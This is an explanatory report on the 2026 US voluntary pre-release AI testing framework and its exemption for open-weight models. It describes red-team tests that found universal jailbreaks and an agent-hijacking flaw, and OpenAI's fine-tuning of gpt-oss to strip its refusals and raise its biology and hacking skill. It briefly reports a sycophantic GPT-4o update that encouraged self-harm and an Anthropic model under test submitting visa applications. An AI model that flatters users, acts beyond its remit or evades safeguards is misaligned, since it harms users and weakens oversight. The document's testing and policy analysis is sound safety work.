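# Do Exemptions for Open-Weight Models Undermine Voluntary Frontier AI Testing?

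## What are open-weight models and voluntary frontier AI tests?

Government specialists in the United States and the United Kingdom test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. They focus on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and look mainly for the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers take part voluntarily because no law requires them to submit a model. The White House finalized a new voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework exempts open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download.

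### Weights and access to them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until calculations that use them produce good answers to questions. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, so every request passes through systems the developer controls. The developer can screen requests with classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous content), keep records, and ban a customer who seems to be planning harm. It can also switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends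 mixed signals* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies on other people's machines.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into levels. Black-box access lets a person send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets a person read the model's internal states as it runs and fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. Ordinary customers of a closed model have black-box access, sometimes with a fine-tuning service that the developer supervises. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this without supervision. They can run the model without the developer's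 classifiers, fine-tune it to add skills or weaken its refusals, share the altered copy, and keep using a version that the developer has since withdrawn.

These freedoms have many lawful uses. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a university laboratory can study the model's internals without asking a company first. Outside evaluators of closed models, by contrast, often get only black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues report. An official tester may therefore see less of a closed model than a hobbyist sees of an open-weight one.

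"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though many people use them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it for any purpose. A fully open-source AI model would include the weights, the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to build something similar. Open-weight developers often release less than that. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, so others can run it on their own infrastructure, but on Moonshot's terms. The difference matters little for safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights but not the training data, and is unlikely to be put off by a licence.

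### How a pre-release test works

The developer first gives the testers early access, often to a version that the public will never see. Developers frequently supply the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. If a model refuses to write attack code, the testers can't tell whether it could, so some developers provide a "helpful-only" variant without the usual refusals.

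Testers also need time, and they tend to get only days. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's testing body and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). Under an executive order of June 2026, US developers may offer the government up to 30 days.

Testers then measure capability. To measure cyber capability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses narrow tasks, which check specific skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 hosts. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*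 (2026), the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The range has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so a high score suggests that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks but is poor evidence that it can attack well-guarded ones.

Biological and chemical capabilities are harder to measure because testers can't ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works. They use proxies instead, and throughout the field there are gaps between proxy scores and real danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model before release with OpenAI's production classifiers off. In one exercise, the model had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. The helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier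 GPT-5.6 Sol. In another exercise, on evading screening, it gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks, but expert reviewers questioned the answer's efficiency and reliability, and its practical value remained uncertain.

A "human uplift" study measures the danger more directly. Researchers can give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for it. The UK body, then called the AI Safety Institute, described the aim as measuring models' counterfactual impact on what bad actors can do. This is close to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

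Capability and safeguards need separate tests because a very capable model may be better protected than a weaker one. To test safeguards, evaluators attack the version that the public will use. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such tests of two of its products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat the protections against biological misuse across many requests. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance, and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. AISI attacked again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in all. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many warnings that a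 real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

CAISI meanwhile tested ChatGPT Agent for ordinary security flaws, first with early access and then after release. It found two flaws that, combined with an attack that hijacks the agent, let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is unusually specific. It also shows that the value of these tests depends heavily on the developer's continuing control of the product. OpenAI could fix the product for every user at once, and could rely on monitoring and bans to catch attackers whom the safeguards missed.

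No public rule determines what happens after a bad test result. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the US administration disclosed no controls that it would impose in light of the tests. The mildest outcome is that the developer fixes the problem before release. A developer may also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers before extending it to more defenders. Officials can also push for a staged release. Chatham House notes that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

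The harshest response so far was the export control that the Commerce Department imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted less than three weeks later. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the control followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could jailbreak the models. The known trigger was therefore these warnings rather than a government test.

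### The bodies that test

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to "major new models" before and after release, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The Trump administration gave it its present name and purpose in June 2025, asking for more attention to the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased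 models, and the agreements allowed for work in classified settings.

CAISI's standing in Washington is less secure than this record suggests. It was told to take down the May announcement shortly after posting it, while the White House was working out the June executive order, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. The order gave CAISI no role. One leader lasted four days in April and the next resigned in July. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained about this turnover in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and asked why CAISI had reportedly been unable to publish some assessments. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its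 British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The British institute tests models before and after release and shares its findings with the developers. According to AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and help companies secure their systems. Google DeepMind has also taken part in its tests. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, though finding them now takes more effort. AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request.

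Both bodies have tested open-weight models too. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and AISI has reported on the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once the weights are public, testers need nobody's permission, so a model exempt from pre-release testing can still be tested later. The exemption affects when testing happens and whether the developer helps. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before the weights were due. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

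### Why developers take part

Testers might leak a company's trade secrets, its engineers have to support the testers, and a long evaluation can delay a launch. Companies take part in voluntary tests anyway for several reasons, and their public statements mention the ones that reflect better on them.

Early warning is the best-documented reason for companies to volunteer. OpenAI did not know about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and finding them took government staff who knew both conventional hacking and AI agents. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason in 2024, praising the US institute's "wide expertise" in a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Reputation is another reason. A company that grades its own model can choose which results to show, and Charnock and colleagues argue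 that well-supported outside evaluations can earn more trust from governments, regulators and the public.

The wish to avoid stricter law is harder to prove because companies seldom announce it, but the timing is suggestive. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their 2024 agreements while California legislators were preparing to vote on a bill to regulate AI development, Campus Technology noted. The June 2026 executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers who prefer to avoid such requirements have an interest in making the voluntary arrangement look sufficient.

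Government goodwill is also valuable to a company when the government is both a customer and able to restrict its sales. But goodwill has proved unreliable. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government still imposed export controls. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be after that. Davis Wright Tremaine had raised a related worry, that officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Cooperation may have done little for Anthropic, though refusing might have left it worse off. Either way, a developer has to consider the chance that a voluntary preview will lead to a compulsory restriction, and an exemption becomes more valuable as that chance grows.

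### Movement and gaps

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form or location of an activity to escape a rule while the activity stays much the same. A developer would do this by publishing a model's weights mainly to avoid the test. Leakage occurs when a regulated activity, or its harm, moves to places or categories the rule does not cover. A coverage gap is risk in the exempt category that would exist even if no one had moved to escape the rule.

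An exemption for open-weight models therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it moves risky development into the open-weight category, because some developers publish weights they would otherwise have kept. The second is whether it leaves dangers untested in models that developers would have published anyway. The answers can differ. If Moonshot would have released Kimi K3's weights under any American rule, the exemption did not cause that release, but it still left any dangers in the model untested beforehand. Testers can measure the capabilities of exempt models directly, but movement can be detected only from what developers do once the exemption exists, and the American one dates from August 2026. Lending and emissions rules with similar exemptions have been in force for much longer, and economists have measured how much activity moved.

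## What did the US framework exempt in August 2026, and what has happened since?

The executive order behind the American tests, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, contains no exemption for open-weight models. Officials added one later, when they wrote the testing framework that the order called for. The order is public, but the White House has not published the framework, and outsiders know its contents only from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

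### The order of 2 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

They had to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director has a consulting role through the Commerce Secretary,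 whom the White House added only after a first draft in May, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A developer can't check its own model against a classified benchmark, so the order lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would score low on it.

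The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the models early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Because the partners come first, the public might wait longer than 30 days, though press accounts usually describe the period as 30 days before release. The rejected May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, BGR notes, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

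This sequence suits a closed model, whose developer can admit users one group at a time. The developer of an open-weight model could also give the weights to a few partners first, but once it published them, it could no longer choose who had the model. The order still does not exempt open-weight models. It defines a covered model by what the model can do, regardless of how the developer distributes it.

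Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

### The framework shown to companies on 4 August

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

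The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. By their account, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after their release.

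People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that "state-of-the-art" refers to performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*), which matches the order. They also expected companies and officials to disagree about which models meet the description.

The framework therefore added a condition that was not in the order. If two models scored the same on the NSA's benchmark, but one developer sold access and the other published the weights, only the developer selling access would have a model to submit.

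The sentence about released models has a limited effect. It restricts how people may read the framework, but agencies keep any powers they have from other sources. It also concerns models that are already public, which can no longer be tested before release.

The review involves more than a wait for the developer of a closed model, and the developer of an open-weight model avoids all of it. According to Axios, the model would be kept in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, who often use an unreleased model in their work. Officials encouraged companies to send versions close to launch, and officials from across the administration would conduct the review.

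It is less clear how many developers had anything to avoid in August. Ramkumar reported that the framework would probably draw in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part because their models were less powerful. American open-weight models were further behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 53.9 for a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. A general index is a poor guide to hacking ability. Still, if "state-of-the-art" is read strictly, the framework might have covered no American open-weight model in August even without the exemption. In that case, the exemption would matter mainly for future models.

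The White House gave no public reason for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open-weight models after the attention Chinese ones had received. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a "closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open-weight models, also had an obvious interest. Its staff took part in the August meetings, where open-source models came up, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The timing fits a lobbying campaign, but no outlet has reported that Huang asked for the exemption.

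### Whose open models are exempt

Reporters described the exemption in two ways. Ramkumar wrote that it covers open models made by US companies, as did Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) of Politico mentioned no such limit in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Their sources said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and the article mentions Chinese developers as part of the recent surge in such models. Nolan went further and wrote that the exclusion seems to remove oversight of the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

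The two descriptions are compatible, because the framework depends on cooperation. By Ramkumar's account, only the makers of closed US models are asked to submit anything, so every Chinese model is outside the framework, open or closed. Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of Moonshot's and Alibaba's models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Another source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

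American and Chinese open-weight models go untested for different reasons. The government could ask Nvidia to submit a model and expect an answer, but under the exemption it has chosen not to ask. It has little to offer Moonshot in return for cooperation. If the White House dropped the exemption, it would probably gain early access to some American models but no Chinese ones. The exemption is therefore not the main reason Chinese models aren't tested early. The reports do not explain how the framework treats open-weight developers in allied countries, such as France's Mistral.

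The administration has considered other measures for Chinese models, according to Axios. In 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered putting developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Officials have also complained more loudly about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and could take action against it. These measures would restrict use after release but would not let American testers examine a Chinese model before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the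 framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

### The reported reversal

When officials presented the exemption to companies at a meeting on 4 August, they said they were already considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, published in the Daily Signal the next day. Some people familiar with the meeting complained about how little guidance they had received. Others said the framework was meant to change as the technology did.

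A firmer report followed on 12 August, when WIRED published "The White House Is Going to Expand Its AI Policy". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized it at length in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within the next few months. Once they reached the same "frontier" capability as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, they would go through pre-release tests like closed models. PYMNTS judged in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) that this would reverse the earlier position or at least soften it.

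"Soften" is probably the better word. GPT-5.6 and Mythos could set a fixed threshold, which open-weight models would reach as they improved, or they could be examples of the frontier at the time, which open-weight models might never reach if closed models kept improving. Either way, the change might have added nothing at first, because Kimi K3 was still well behind the most cyber-capable US models in the joint British and American test in July.

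The officials wanted the change partly for national security, but they also worried that if only closed models could gain official recognition, businesses might hesitate to use open ones, even cheaper ones. Some feared that the exemption could therefore make American companies less willing to develop open models, although they accepted that up to 30 days of testing could also hold back development. Nolan had heard the same worry from the industry a week earlier, when smaller and open-source companies feared that customers would move to "government-approved" closed models.

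If a government review works as a seal of approval, being exempt from it is a disadvantage, and some developers might keep their weights closed to qualify. This would be the opposite of the usual expectation that an exemption attracts developers to the exempt category. Officials and companies have predicted this effect, but no sales figures or release decisions support it so far.

The framework stayed secret into the autumn. On 9 September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish it, as Gold (2026) first reported in Semafor's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy nonprofit that led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote that the framework "must be public". The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) adds that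 officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, so the developers most affected by the exemption had not seen its wording. According to Mitchell, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had by then requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that the offices involved cannot claim executive privilege.

Based on public evidence, the exemption probably still stands. No source up to early December 2026 reports that the expansion has taken effect. The White House has announced no amendment, and no developer has publicly said it submitted an open-weight model under the framework. However, the "next few months" mentioned in the August report may not be over, and officials could have changed an unpublished document without telling anyone outside the process.

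### The Accord and its deadlines

The next public step was a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

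Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
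- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord covers a wider range of dangers than the order's cyber benchmark. But as reported, it does not call on companies to give the government a model before release, and its auditor works for the company. It creates no new legal requirement but leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

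The companies gave no dates in September, but they agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the Accord "nonbinding".

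It is unclear whether any of this applies to open-weight releases, because the published accounts of the Accord do not mention them. The commitments apply to companies, and Nvidia and Meta both publish weights, so a frontier model from either would presumably need the same internal controls and audit before release. Much of the Accord would have little effect after the weights were published, because the company would no longer control the copies.

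Ramkumar reported that Meta's models might not be advanced enough for the August framework, so the company could also argue that some of its open releases are not "frontier" models and fall outside the Accord. Most open-weight developers have not signed the Accord, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and smaller developers such as Arcee AI and Reflection. At best, under the Accord, privately hired auditors review the open-weight releases of the six companies that signed it.

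### How voluntary is it?

The regime is voluntary in law. An official told WIRED that it remains so largely because Trump insists that formal regulation would help China catch up. But the order's promise about licensing covers only the part that deals with frontier models. The order did not change the government's other powers over technology companies, and the government used one of them ten days later.

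On 12 June the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though the company had cooperated with officials before release. After that, every developer knew the government could take a leading model off the market within a day or two, under rules nobody outside government had seen. In an August letter to the administration, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked for an unclassified account, within 30 days, of the standards officials use when they restrict a model's development, release, export or continued use.

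OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that developers understood this. Ramkumar reports that the company delayed its newest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. This may be the same episode as the limited first release of GPT-5.6, which reportedly followed a government request. A company in a close commercial race doesn't usually hold back a product for an optional procedure that doesn't exist yet, but OpenAI may have preferred to wait a few weeks to learn the rules, or wanted to avoid what happened to Anthropic. No account shows that officials threatened the company. Industry executives told Ramkumar they thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised a safety concern about the model.

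Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under a licensing regime, officials can refuse a developer permission to release a model. Nobody has reported a refusal under the August framework, or a punishment for staying out. The evidence supports a claim of informal pressure, strongest on the few companies with the most to lose from a hostile government.

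That pressure continued in October, when the Super Intelligence Force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The warning was firm for a government that had described its agreement with the same companies as self-policing two weeks earlier.

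The exemption therefore spares open-weight developers more than a 30-day wait. A company that nobody has asked to submit a model can't offend officials by declining, and it doesn't have to show them a model they might then restrict. But companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. If they can't, the programme may not be voluntary for them in the ordinary sense.

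## Can a pre-release test say anything useful about weights that anyone can change?

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, made the strongest technical argument for the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), which the Washington Examiner published two days after officials showed the framework to companies. He wrote that a review of a closed model examines one defined object that stays under the developer's control. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people fine-tune them, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, connect them to tools and create thousands of variants. He argued that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still leave users with a "misleading government-approved glow".

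His premise is accurate. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper reports about 7,000 open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025. A test of the original can still be useful, depending on what the testers measured and whether they tried modifying the model themselves.

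### Nobody can recall published weights

The usual reply to Oktenli is that the pre-release test is the last chance to act. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, produced the framework together.

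Tests of closed models also go out of date, but with less damage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. A test of the earlier version could not have caught the fault. OpenAI could still correct it, but could not have done so with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

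Before publishing the weights, a developer can still delay release, retrain the model, keep it closed or give users access in stages. Defenders can use the time too. The UK's AI Security Institute describes open models' lag behind closed ones in cyber capability as a period in which defenders can prepare, and they could learn from an early test of an open-weight model whether that period was about to end.

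Because the release of weights is irreversible, testing them beforehand is more valuable, but only if the results apply to the models people will later run. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, responds to the objection that anyone can change the weights by arguing that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a good argument for building safeguards but a weaker one for testing them. The comparison is also uneven, because the developer of a closed model can watch for tampering and ban the customer.

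### Capability, safeguards and deployed systems

Testers can measure a model's capability, its safeguards, and how the finished product behaves with its tools and permissions. Capability matters most once the weights are public because, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, it determines the most help a model could give a terrorist.

Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability remains valid after its weights are published. If testers find that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, the original file will still have that ability however many variants other people make. Evidence that a model lacks a capability is less reliable, because someone may add the missing skill by fine-tuning. Oktenli's argument therefore applies much more to reassuring results than to alarming ones, and the alarming ones are the main reason for testing.

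Test results about safeguards mostly don't hold after release, because users can remove the developer's classifiers, and refusals trained into the weights are only a little more durable. Researchers who design tamper-resistant models often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also weaken a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

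The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers. But lack of skill may not be much of a barrier. Tse and colleagues observe that one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download and run. Oktenli is therefore largely right about safeguards. Certifying that an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests would mislead people.

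He is also right that a test of weights can't predict how every later system will behave. An AI agent with passwords, a browser and access to a live network can do things that the same model can't do alone. Oktenli wants the government to test high-risk deployments as they run, including their tools and permissions. These tests would be useful for a bank or power company that cooperates, but they would miss a criminal who runs the model on private machines, and they would take place after the weights were public.

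Meta's Muse Spark shows why a developer can't simply apply its safety judgement of a closed model to an open one. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the closed model's catastrophic risks acceptable partly because of its "deployment safeguards". According to MacCarthy, Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously for that reason. Before publishing the weights, Meta would need to judge the risks again without relying on those safeguards.

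### Training gpt-oss for harm before its release

Testers can modify the weights before release, as an attacker might afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, whose release it had delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's best internal methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

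The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. Next they trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in hacking. The biology version had a web browser and specialist data. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

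The researchers compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a "High" rating means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology training made a clear difference. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and scored below o3 on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, the nonprofit that later examined GPT-6 Astra, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

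The hacking training did very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from weak general skills. For example, models wasted time on slow commands or gave up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice didn't fix these weaknesses.

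The American framework reportedly uses cyber benchmarks to decide which models it covers, and cyber capability was the area that fine-tuning changed least. An official cyber score for the unmodified gpt-oss would have remained roughly accurate after this attack, so Oktenli's objection looks weakest where the framework applies. However, this evidence comes from one 2025 model, which OpenAI had already trained extensively to act as an agent. An attacker might be able to add more capability to a model that had received less of this training.

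Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk to that already posed by existing models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the researchers openly acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools were simple. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

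Much of the obsolescence argument fails against a test of this design, because the test measures what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model. A hobbyist's variant released a few days later is unlikely to overturn the results. Better training methods or tools could, but probably over months or years.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A worst-case test can reveal a danger but can't remove it. If a developer could build safeguards that survived fine-tuning, testers could also measure them before release and expect the results to hold afterward. But attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model have mostly hidden it, and a little further training brings it back.

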